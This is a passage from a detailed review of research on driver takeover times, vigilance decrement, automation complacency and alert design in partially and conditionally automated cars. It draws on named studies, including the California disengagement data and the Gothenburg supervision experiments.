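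Operators have advantages over a typical experiment participant. Their job is to watch the road, while many experiments give people something else to do. Google's operators were also formally trained in difficult conditions, including simulated rain. Operators may also expect trouble because some cars disengage often. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, reports that Mercedes recorded 1,024 disengagements in 1,739 miles in its first annual report, or about one every 1.7 miles. But frequent practice cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's cars went more than 1,200 miles between disengagements and its operators were just as fast on average.

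Google and Mercedes had nearly the same mean takeover time, but Mercedes's times varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds compared with Google's 0.53. By the same log-normal calculation as before, one takeover in 100 would last longer than about 2.7 seconds at Google and about 4.4 at Mercedes. Rafaela Vasquez took three seconds to take over when Uber's software disengaged 19 minutes before the Tempe crash. By this estimate, fewer than 1% of Google's takeovers and about 3% of Mercedes's were that slow. These are percentages of takeovers rather than drivers, and Mercedes was running only two cars, so a few operators may account for most of its figures.

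Banerjee and colleagues examined a longer run of the reports, up to November 2016, and found a similar mean of 0.85 seconds, again with a long tail. They also found that takeover times rose as a company's cars covered more miles, and interpreted this as operators becoming less alert as the software improved. The correlations were weak, at 0.19 for Google's cars and 0.11 for Mercedes's, so mileage accounts for less than 4% of the variation. They warn that results from people trained and paid to stay alert may not carry over to ordinary users, which seems right.

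### How far to trust the figures

The operators' times depend on what companies chose to record. California's rule measured the time from the car's alert until the operator "assumed manual control", but didn't specify how far the wheel or pedal had to move. That could easily make the times look shorter than those from experiments that stop timing only after two degrees of steering. Some companies gave only an upper limit, such as "less than one second", and Dixit and colleagues had to leave those out. Volkswagen reported one takeover of nearly four hours. Banerjee and colleagues suspect a mistake but could not confirm it, and a single entry like that would badly distort any average that included it.

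This record is hard to extend to newer cars. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time* (2019), an engineering paper that also uses the Californian data, notes that only early versions of the annual report required takeover times. The state has since moved towards narrower reporting. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a measure that covers only cases where a test driver steps in because of a relevant system failure. Stakeholders had wanted this measure in place of disengagement reports.

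Simulators also distort the times. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. Participants in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may take their time. Favaro and colleagues list one comparison by Eriksson and others in which people took 4.56 seconds to complete a takeover in a simulator but 3.08 seconds in a Tesla on a closed track. This is weak evidence because it is a single comparison and a closed track is calmer than a real road. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may still be reliable about the direction of an effect, for example that a handheld phone slows people down, even if the number of seconds is off.

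Liang and colleagues take the gap between the Californian operators and the mostly simulated experiments as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results. But the operators were trained and watching the road as well as being in real cars, and any of these could explain why they were faster.

Drivers in experiments probably take over faster than they would on the road because they expect to have to. People who volunteer for a study of automated driving can guess that they will have to take over at some point, and many do so repeatedly. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through more than one condition, and the second takeover is about a second faster than the first. Favaro and colleagues add that a visible construction site or lane closure can put drivers on guard before any alert sounds. An owner who has driven for months without a takeover request has no such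 practice or forewarning, so the relevant figure for her is the time for a first takeover, which is likely to be longer than the published averages.

The most serious gap in the average takeover times is that they leave out the worst outcomes. In some experiments, a few participants did nothing before the simulated crash, so they had no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to say what time budget would be safe. They note that real crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and an average of 2.72 seconds does not show how often that happens.

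## Does a quick takeover mean a safe one?

Takeover time does not measure whether the driver's first input was the right one. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. They described drivers' earliest responses to a request as "intuitive actions without full awareness of the takeover situation".

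Drivers can put their hands on the wheel before they look at the road. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) gave 33 drivers on a Swedish test track a takeover request. Of these, 26 looked first at the dashboard, and 14 of those 26 put their hands on the wheel next. A car that treated hands on the wheel as proof of readiness would have handed control to some drivers who had not yet looked at the road.

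### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied drivers who were watching the road and still failed to act. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers. On a track near Gothenburg, the participants had to supervise a Volvo XC90 as they would a Level 2 system, while it drove itself almost faultlessly for about 30 minutes behind a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h.

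Then the lead car swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. The test car was about three seconds away from the obstacle. Drivers could also have seen it earlier, from a curve at least 11 seconds away, before the lead car hid it again.

The team ran three experiments, adding more instruction and more reminders as they went:

| Experiment | Drivers | Instruction | Attention reminders | Result |
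|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief and general | None | The car braked by itself, and six drivers steered |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual covering the car's limits | For looking away | 5 crashed (31%) |
| 3, first half | 30 | Classroom training | For looking away | 7 crashed (23%) |
| 3, second half | 30 | Classroom training | For looking away or taking hands off the wheel | 9 crashed (30%) |

Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers in the first experiment were soon looking away or closing their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle, a dummy, appeared. The car began braking two seconds before it would have hit the dummy, and only one driver had started to steer by then.

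In the other two experiments, the car neither braked for the obstacle nor warned of it. The reminders worked as intended. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received reminders were looking ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. All five who crashed in the second experiment had been looking ahead throughout the last five seconds.

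Victor and colleagues summarise this as crashing with "eyes on the conflict object", which is slightly too strong. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Inattention probably contributed to some of the crashes, but it cannot explain why drivers who watched throughout also crashed.

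### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch: the driver expects the car to deal with a hazard, but it won't. They compare it to two players who let a ball drop between them because each thinks the other will catch it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. One driver who crashed recalled thinking that "it might handle this". Eleven of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

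Drivers had little time to wait before acting. Braking from 70 km/h at 8 metres per second squared takes up 1.2 seconds of the time budget, so a driver who first saw the obstacle when the lead car moved aside had about 1.8 seconds to start braking and still stop short of it. A driver who steered around it instead could wait a little longer.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time their responses. They compared the 46 who reported high trust with the 26 who reported low trust. Both groups looked visibly surprised at about the same point, typically around 7.5 seconds before the obstacle. But the low-trust drivers steered a median of 1.9 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust drivers. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. Of the drivers who crashed, none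 braked, about half never steered, and a third never touched the wheel.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers respond to "looming", the way an object's image grows as they approach it. Someone who expects the car to brake will let the image grow larger before concluding that something is wrong. This would explain why two people can notice the same obstacle at the same moment but act nearly a second apart.

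The researchers asked drivers about trust after the event, which weakens the evidence. A driver who has just hit a dummy car may say "I trusted it" because that is the easiest explanation. High trust also did not make a crash inevitable, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

Some of the drivers may not have noticed the obstacle when it first came into view. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed it before the lead car moved, although the video showed their eyes pointing towards it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to see something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. Victor and colleagues mention the possibility but think it more likely that drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly. Both explanations could be true, and the drivers who crashed did tend to show surprise later than the rest.

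The way people behaved earlier in the drive gave some indication of who would crash. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the full half hour for 54 of the drivers and found three warning signs:

- looking at the road ahead too little, which Pipkorn and colleagues report was true of 70% of those who crashed
- keeping the gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road
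- taking a long time to look back at the road after an attention reminder

An algorithm that combined all three signs was very good at picking out the drivers who crashed, and it could run live in a car with an eye tracker. But it had so few crashes to learn from that it could easily have picked up quirks of this group, so it needs testing on new drivers. The second sign, a fixed forward stare, is a problem for existing driver monitoring systems because a simple camera check would rate it as good attention.

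### Do hands on the wheel help?

Holding the wheel made no measurable difference when the obstacle was straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the two halves of the third experiment. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel steered 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, and the others steered 1.6 seconds before it, a difference well within what chance would produce. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the hands-on rule had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

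Hands on the wheel may matter more when the car steers wrongly, because a driver who feels the wheel turn can resist it by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers coped better if the car had required them to hold the wheel whenever they ignored reminders to look at the road.

### Can training correct the expectation?

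Drivers in Victor's third experiment took a 30-minute class, usually some days before the drive. They were told that the car would not detect objects on the road and were given an example where the driver had to brake or steer around one. Sixteen of the 60 (27%) still crashed, compared with 31% of those who had only read a manual. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of smooth driving can outweigh what people learned in class.

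Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, varied the training and the car separately. Working at Virginia Tech for the US road safety regulator, they modified the steering of an Infiniti Q50 to create two versions. One stayed in the middle of the lane and handled most curves, while the other wandered between the lane markings and needed help with curves. They told half of the 96 drivers to expect the better system and half to expect the worse one, but half of each group drove the other one. After about 45 minutes on public roads, the drivers moved to a test track, where the car either steered out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that another car had blocked from view.

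Neither the training nor the car's real ability changed how fast people responded to the surprise. But before it, on public roads, drivers trained to expect the better system took their hands off the wheel more often, even in the car that wandered.

The response times are weaker evidence than they look. The two kinds of training differed only in what drivers were told about steering, so they had no particular reason to respond differently to a slow vehicle ahead. Only half the participants experienced the lane departure, which leaves about 12 people for each combination of training and car.

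Several drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle and said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". Like the Gothenburg drivers, they were looking at the road. Waiting was more reasonable here, because the Infiniti's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, could slow the car.

### Measuring the quality of a takeover

Researchers record how quickly people take over far more consistently than how well. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, combined 36 simulator studies. All of them reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and only eight a crash rate. Zhang's meta-analysis did not cover quality at all. These are some of the measures that Cao and colleagues found:

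| Measure | What it captures | Papers using it, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting something: the gap divided by the closing speed, at its lowest point | 17 |
| Maximum lateral acceleration | How violently the car swerved | 5 |
| Variation in lane position | How steadily the driver steered after taking over | 19 |
| Number of collisions | Whether the takeover failed outright | 7 |

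Crashes are the outcome that matters, but small experiments measure them poorly. If none of 15 drivers crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The other measures give a result for every driver, but they are less direct. A hard swerve, for example, can be a panicked mistake or the only way left to avoid a crash.

Short time budgets make people respond sooner and drive worse. A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues, summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues (2022), estimated that each second removed from the budget shortens takeover time by only about 0.27 seconds, so most of the lost time comes out of what is left for the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that people given five or seven seconds steered later than drivers who had been in control all along, sometimes left their lane, and accelerated or braked two to three times as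 hard.

Much of this follows from physics. Suppose a driver has to move *d* metres sideways in *t* seconds, accelerating to one side for half of that time and slowing the sideways movement for the other half. The acceleration she needs is

a = 4d / t²

Moving three metres sideways in three seconds requires an acceleration of about 1.3 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. Doing it in 1.5 seconds requires 5.3, more than half of what tyres can usually manage on a dry road. Halving the time quadruples the acceleration needed, even for a driver who understands the situation perfectly, so poor scores after a short time budget don't prove that the driver was confused.

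Pipkorn and colleagues' 2022 experiment shows that drivers can take over sooner and still manoeuvre less smoothly. Drivers received the takeover request either nine or 18 seconds before the obstacle. Both groups took 2.7 seconds on average to put a hand on the wheel, and the nine-second group switched off the automation slightly sooner, after 4.4 seconds rather than 5.0. But its maximum lateral acceleration averaged 2.5 metres per second squared, against 1.5 for the 18-second group, though nobody in either group came close to crashing.

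Quick and safe responses can also go together across different experiments. Soares and colleagues found both shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in the simpler experiments, which used basic simulators and gave drivers nothing else to do. An easy situation makes drivers both fast and safe, but drivers also respond quickly when a short time budget means they are already in danger. A takeover time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing why the driver responded at that speed.

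### Novice drivers and a staged obstacle

There is strong evidence that the Gothenburg crashes didn't happen simply because the test was too hard, although the obstacle came into full view very late. Pipkorn and colleagues repeated the scenario with the dummy car in their 2022 experiment. Fifteen of their drivers used only adaptive cruise control, so they were steering for themselves, and all 15 avoided the dummy car. In Victor's third experiment, eight of the 30 drivers who met the dummy car while supervising hit it. If supervising made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all eight crashes falling in that group.

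The 33 drivers who received a takeover request also avoided the dummy car, although they had been free to read or use a phone until the request sounded. After they switched off the automation, a voice told them to drive the car, which made it clear that driving was now their job. Pipkorn's *Automation aftereffects* describes a similar result with road works instead of a dummy car. Everyone switched off the automation in good time and nobody crashed, though they drove slightly faster and less smoothly than after manual driving. These results are encouraging for Level 3, but they depended on the experimenters knowing where the hazard was, since the dummy car was not yet in view with 18 seconds to go.

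The staging is a more serious objection. The drivers knew they were in a study, had test staff in the back seat and met no other traffic. Some drivers who hit the bag said that the test was controlled and that hitting the bag would probably not have been dangerous. Hitting a rubbish bag may be a sensible choice on a real road. But drivers hit the dummy car about as often as the bag (27% and 28%). The cruise-control drivers were also in a staged test, and they steered around the dummy.

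That comparison does not rule out the possibility that people supervising an experimental car trusted Volvo's staff not to let them crash, which people doing their own steering have less reason to do. The 28% figure should therefore not be applied to public roads. The finding that people can watch a hazard and wait for the car to respond is better supported, because the Virginia Tech drivers did the same in a different car and said so.

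The drivers were new to the system, while owners have months to learn what their cars can do. Whether that experience helps depends on what they learn.

### What repeated exposure changes

Practice speeds up takeovers, and a scare can improve supervision. After the surprise event at Virginia Tech, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, and paid less attention to the texts and videos the experimenters had given them. But their stated trust in the system did not fall significantly, and it rose over the whole session. The session lasted about four hours, which was too short to show how long the extra care would last.

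Experiencing one failure does not necessarily prepare a driver for a different one. In Victor's second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag, a rate no better than in the third experiment, which had no drift. The car eventually steered back by itself if the driver did not intervene, so some drivers may have concluded that it corrects its own mistakes.

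Trouble-free driving teaches people to leave things to the car. After only a couple of hours on public roads, most drivers in *Do you trust me?*, an experiment on automated evasive manoeuvres, did not intervene when the car reacted to a hazard that had suddenly come into view. The experimenters inferred trust from this inaction and did not measure it by questionnaire. Doing nothing was harmless here because the car was dealing with the hazard, but a driver can't tell whether the car will handle the next one.

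People also generalise from what they have seen. Russell and colleagues describe a 2012 simulator study by Itoh in which drivers repeatedly watched adaptive cruise control slow down for a vehicle that was coming to a stop. Some then expected it to brake for a vehicle that was already stationary, which it could not do. Russell and colleagues also describe work by Beggiato and Krems (2013), who gave people wrong descriptions of adaptive cruise control and found that their beliefs became more accurate as they used it.

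Experience can correct a driver's belief about her car only if she meets the situation that the belief is about. An owner who passes faded lane markings every day will soon learn that her car struggles with them. But she may drive for years without coming across a stationary car hidden behind the one in front, and every uneventful trip gives her another reason to expect that her car would stop for one.

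## Why do people supervising automation lose attention?

During the Second World War, airborne radar observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching for the blips that marked German U-boats. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

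In the Clock Test that Mackworth devised, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Observers pressed a key when they saw a double jump. A session lasted two hours, and each half hour had only 12 double jumps among roughly 1,800 movements. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and 28% in the last.

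People watching for rare signals become worse at detecting them as the task goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Underload on the Road*, a review of 20 studies of driving with automation, McWilliams and Ward (2021) report that most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. They add that people are more prone to it when the task is undemanding and signals are rare. Supervising a Level 2 car on a motorway meets both conditions. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one such car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. By comparison, Mackworth's observers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average.

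Mackworth also found things that helped: shorter watches, rest breaks, telling people how they were doing and, for a while, amphetamines.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to leave people with a job they do badly. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, but almost every step of its argument also applies to cars.

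Designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable. They cannot automate all of it, so they leave the person with the parts that were too hard to program and the job of watching the machine. If the machine is good, the person rarely has to act, so they get out of practice and lose track of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that plant operators liked to arrive well before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. A person who has to take over in an emergency gets no such time. The machine usually hands over when something unusual has happened, which calls for a better than average operator, but supervising the machine has made the person worse at the task.

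Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An alarm is the obvious remedy, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm was not working. In a Level 2 car, only the driver could notice, and the alarm is there because drivers lose attention.

The half-hour limit on attention is too strong, since Mackworth's observers still caught 72% of the signals at the end of two hours. Lack of practice is also less of a problem for drivers than for chemical plant operators, because most car owners still drive by hand on some roads. It is more serious that drivers stop paying attention and lose track of the traffic around them.

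Nor does the argument show that better automation makes a car more dangerous. The number of failures that nobody catches is

missed failures per mile = failures per mile × share the driver misses

Suppose a car needs help once every 200 miles and its driver misses one in 100 of those occasions. That makes one missed failure every 20,000 miles. If an update reduces the need for help to once every 2,000 miles, the driver would have to miss more than one in ten before the car became less safe than it was. Bainbridge's irony is that better software leads the driver to miss a larger share of failures, which offsets some of the safety gain. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

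### Complacency

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the best-known experiment in 1993. In four half-hour sessions on a simplified flight simulation, volunteers kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and fixed faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it occasionally missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between higher and lower every ten minutes for others.

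People watched gauges with the help of an automated system while doing two other jobs. Those whose system never varied caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system varied caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people did all three jobs without automatic help, they caught more than 70% of the faults.

In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the automated gauges, and they caught nearly all the faults. They did badly when they also had other work and the automation seemed to be working well, because they gave their attention to the other work. The difference is hard to explain if automation simply bores people into missing faults.

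Neville Moray, a specialist in human monitoring of machines, pointed out that a busy person should check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, and will then miss some of its failures by chance. On this view, a low detection rate does not prove complacency. An experimenter would have to show that people check less often than the machine's record justifies. The objection is sound, but it doesn't solve the car maker's problem, because a driver who checks a reliable system at a reasonable rate can still miss a failure and hit a pedestrian.

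In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) apply the idea to cars in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*. They write that drivers who are confident that the system will handle nearly everything give less attention to the tasks it performs. In the Tempe crash, the competing task was Rafaela Vasquez's use of her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's failure to guard against its operators' "automation complacency" among the contributing factors.

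Drivers can become complacent about alerts too, because alerts are part of the automation. A driver who has learned that the chime always comes in time has a good reason to stop looking for hazards herself. The 1993 experiment suggests that people would stay more watchful if the system were occasionally unreliable, but a manufacturer could not sensibly sell such a system.

### Boredom, exhaustion or daydreaming

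Complacency explains why people neglect the road for something else, but it explains less well why Mackworth's observers missed signals when they had no other task and no machine to trust. Psychologists have three main explanations for those misses, and each suggests something different an alert could do. The theories are about missed signals, not alarms, so the last column of this table is an inference from them.

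| Explanation | What goes wrong | Effect of adding a small task | What an alert could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little stimulation | The person's arousal sinks because so little happens | Helps | Rouse the driver, until the road goes quiet again |
| Exhausted mental resources | Continuous watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply | Makes things worse | Point to the hazard, but leave the driver as tired as before |
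| Mind-wandering | Thoughts drift to other matters | Helps if it interrupts the drift | Bring the driver's thoughts back, without supplying what she missed |

Supporters of the exhaustion theory point out that people rate monitoring tasks as demanding and stressful, even though watching a car drive itself looks like rest. But Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, object that after decades of research nobody has defined the "resource" that is supposed to run out. It does not seem to be energy, since the brain uses a nearly constant amount whether a person is working at a task or resting. They suggest instead that connections between brain cells strengthen during waking activity, and that the load builds up until sleep reduces it. If they are right, a driver who takes a break in a lay-by may not fully recover.

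Thomson and colleagues combine the theories, proposing that daydreaming uses attention that the task needs, so a person can be bored and short of attention at once. McWilliams and Ward doubt that existing driving studies can separate the causes. Of the 20 studies they reviewed, 11 mention mind-wandering, fatigue from having too little to do, or both. Researchers have attributed similar results, such as slower responses and more blinking, to either cause.

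### Hazard detection in simulated cars

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton turned Mackworth's test into a driving task. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), 22 people sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes while they watched for hazards that its software could not detect. As the drive went on, they caught fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they caught. They also reported a high workload and rising distress.

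The group's next experiment, with 60 drivers, tested the exhaustion theory. The car travelled through fog at 60 mph, passing cars stopped at junctions. Half the drivers passed one every two seconds and the rest every four. They had to press a button when they saw a stopped car sticking out 38 centimetres into the lane, as about one in 19 did. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that detection fell by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes, depending on the condition. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group detected only about 88% of the cars sticking out. Most of the fall came between the first and second ten minutes, which fits McWilliams and Ward's timing.

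Drivers who met twice as many cars caught a smaller share of the dangerous ones. Greenlee's team concluded that overload was to blame, since boredom should have had the opposite effect. But the results only show that drivers do worse from the start when the watching task is harder. If exhaustion caused the decline over time, detection should have fallen faster in the harder conditions, and the differences in the rate of decline were not statistically significant. With 15 drivers in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to find them.

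The task was also very different from motorway driving. At 60 mph, a junction every two seconds means one every 54 metres, and each stopped car was visible for only a third of a second. People would probably find that tiring. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and the tasks in published experiments on driving vigilance, and they consider it an open question what vigilance means on real roads.

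A stronger test of automation itself is to give people the same watching task with and without it. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) did this over 40 minutes in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to the summary by Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) in *Mind the road*, both groups caught fewer hazards over time, but only the automated group became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. Automation therefore seems to add to the loss of attention that already occurs on long, dull drives.

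### Do extra tasks help?

Giving drivers something to do should improve their attention if boredom is the cause, and worsen it if exhaustion is. Mishler and Chen tested this in *Boring but Demanding* with 117 student drivers. The students watched a 45-minute video from a simulated Level 2 car, in which an oncoming car appeared about every two seconds. They had to press the space bar whenever one crossed the centre line, which 68 of the 1,350 cars did.

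One group only watched. During the drive, a second group also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions on simple general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month. A third group answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph.

Across all the groups, detection fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8% in the last, so misses rose from 1.3% to 6.2%, nearly five times as many. Average response time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds. The students who answered general-knowledge questions caught 98.0% overall, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups, though their responses slowed about as much as everyone else's.

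Neither theory predicted this pattern. If boredom causes inattention, both kinds of question should help, and if exhaustion causes it, both should hurt. Mishler and Chen suggest that any question makes people more alert, but that a question about the road also makes them search the scene, which competes with watching for hazards, so the two effects cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

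They also looked at what kind of mistake people made. A driver can miss a hazard because she cannot tell it from harmless traffic, or because she needs to be surer before she presses the button. Signal detection theory, the standard way of separating the two, uses the share of hazards a person reports (hits) and the share of harmless events she reports by mistake (false alarms):

sensitivity *d′* = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

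criterion *c* = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Mishler and Chen used related measures that do not assume a bell curve, but the group averages give the idea:

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 98.7% | 2.7% | 4.15 | −0.15 |
| Last quarter | 93.8% | 2.1% | 3.58 | 0.25 |

The students became less able to pick out hazards (lower sensitivity) and more reluctant to respond (a more cautious criterion). Researchers usually take the first as a sign of exhaustion and the second as a sign of disengagement, so Mishler and Chen conclude that both contributed. Some of the caution may have come from the study's design, because hazards were more frequent in the practice session than in the real one and the students may have adjusted to the lower rate. But the design cannot be the whole reason, since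 the group that answered general-knowledge questions had the same practice and its caution increased less.

### Brain recordings

Button presses can miss a loss of attention that has not yet caused an error, so some researchers record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people do two one-hour night drives in a simulator, one driving by hand and one supervising automation. Three kinds of brain rhythm that the team associated with fatigue were stronger under automation and grew over the hour. By the last ten minutes, the drivers' eyes were closed about three times as much under automation as when driving by hand. The drivers felt sleepier after both drives than at the start, but not significantly sleepier after the automated drive than after the manual one, so they may not have noticed the difference.

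They also detected hazards just as well under automation as by hand, with accuracy of 98.8% and 98.9% respectively. Reaction times did not differ overall between the two conditions, nor did they worsen overall. The most likely reason is that the task was easy, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. Each parked car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, about ten times as long as in Greenlee's 60-driver experiment. The result suggests that a tired supervisor may still catch a hazard that is plain to see and stays in view, and mainly miss brief or ambiguous ones.

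Other experiments also found changes in workload and fatigue without a consistent drop in performance. Körber and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, had 20 people supervise a simulated motorway drive for 42.5 minutes. Their minds wandered more by the end, but their reactions to tones did not consistently slow. McWilliams and Ward describe two further experiments in which drivers watched for particular billboards or for red cars, and reactions did not slow significantly in either. These extra tasks may have kept people alert, which would hide the effect the researchers were looking for.

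Attention can also drop before drivers have had time to get tired. In an experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, 20 people drove for about five minutes at a time and pressed a button whenever they heard a high-pitched tone among lower ones. A brain response called the P3, which grows with the attention a person gives to an event, was smaller when the car was driving itself. This may be because, as Young and Stanton suggested, people's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an undemanding task. The finding matters for alerts because the brain responded less strongly to a sound, but it does not show that drivers would fail to hear an alarm, which is usually louder and more urgent than a laboratory tone.

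Evidence from real cars is harder to interpret. In an experiment by Biondi and colleagues that McWilliams and Ward describe, 22 people drove on a highway for an hour and pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly under automation, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive, which the researchers interpreted as a vigilance decrement. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver’s Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* also reports slower button responses under Level 2 automation, but interprets them as a sign that drivers were paying more attention to the road, which left less for the button. Its EEG recordings support that interpretation, because alpha waves, which tend to strengthen as attention drops, were weaker under automation than in manual driving.

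A slow response to a vibration can mean either that the driver's attention has drifted or that she is concentrating on something else. People who are new to a system may well watch it closely because it makes them nervous, and AAA's participants reported more nervousness when using automation. Finding out whether drivers still watch the system closely after months of ownership requires studies that follow them on public roads.

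### What an alert can restore

An alert can correct the direction of a driver's gaze faster than it can correct anything else. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. The time they had spent looking away made no difference to how often or how fast they detected an imminent hazard. Drivers seem to notice an obvious danger straight ahead without having to understand the rest of the traffic. However, participants only had to press a button, which is easier than choosing a safe manoeuvre.

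Drivers who are not attending to the traffic have often just moved their attention elsewhere. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, found that 27 people looked at roadside billboards more during a ten-minute automated drive than during a manual one, and recognised more of them afterwards. They had attention to spare, and a chime could plausibly redirect it to the road.

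But a message may only help drivers respond to what it is about. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, tested 39 people in a simulated Level 1 car, which controlled its speed while they steered. When the car read electronic road signs aloud, drivers responded 158 metres before the sign on average, compared with 67 metres when they had to read it. Much of that gain came from the recording finishing before the text was fully legible. The spoken messages did not help drivers notice the brake lights of the car ahead any faster, or reduce how often their minds wandered.

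Pi-Ruano and colleagues still argue that the spoken messages had a lasting effect on alertness. Drivers who heard them in their first session reacted to brake lights sooner in both sessions, after 1.8 seconds instead of 2.15. This is weak evidence, because the two groups already differed in how prone they were to mind-wandering.

Drivers take longer to recover their knowledge of the surrounding traffic. Suppose an alert sounds because a lorry has stopped ahead, and a car in the next lane is 50 metres behind and gaining at 30 km/h. It will draw level in six seconds. The driver can see the car with one glance in the mirror, but she has to keep looking, or look again, to judge how fast it is approaching, which she would already know if she had been watching. With a time budget of seven seconds, she may do better to brake in her own lane than to change lanes after one glance. An alert that shows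 where the hazard is would shorten her search, but it would not tell her how the traffic around her had moved over the last half minute.

Wakefulness is even harder to restore with an alert. A loud alert can wake a sleeping driver, but people are often groggy for minutes after waking, far longer than any emergency allows. A drowsy driver may respond to the alert about as fast as a rested one but then steer less steadily. Drivers may also underestimate how drowsy the automated drive is making them, as Scanlon's drivers perhaps did, and so see less reason to stop and rest.

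## What makes an alert noticed and understood?

A driver looking at her phone may miss a light on the dashboard, because her eyes pick out detail only near the point she is looking at, but she can hear a chime from any direction. *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task* cites an experiment in which people put their hands on the wheel an average of 3.9 seconds sooner after a sound and a light together than after a light alone. Zhang's meta-analysis found a smaller advantage for sound.

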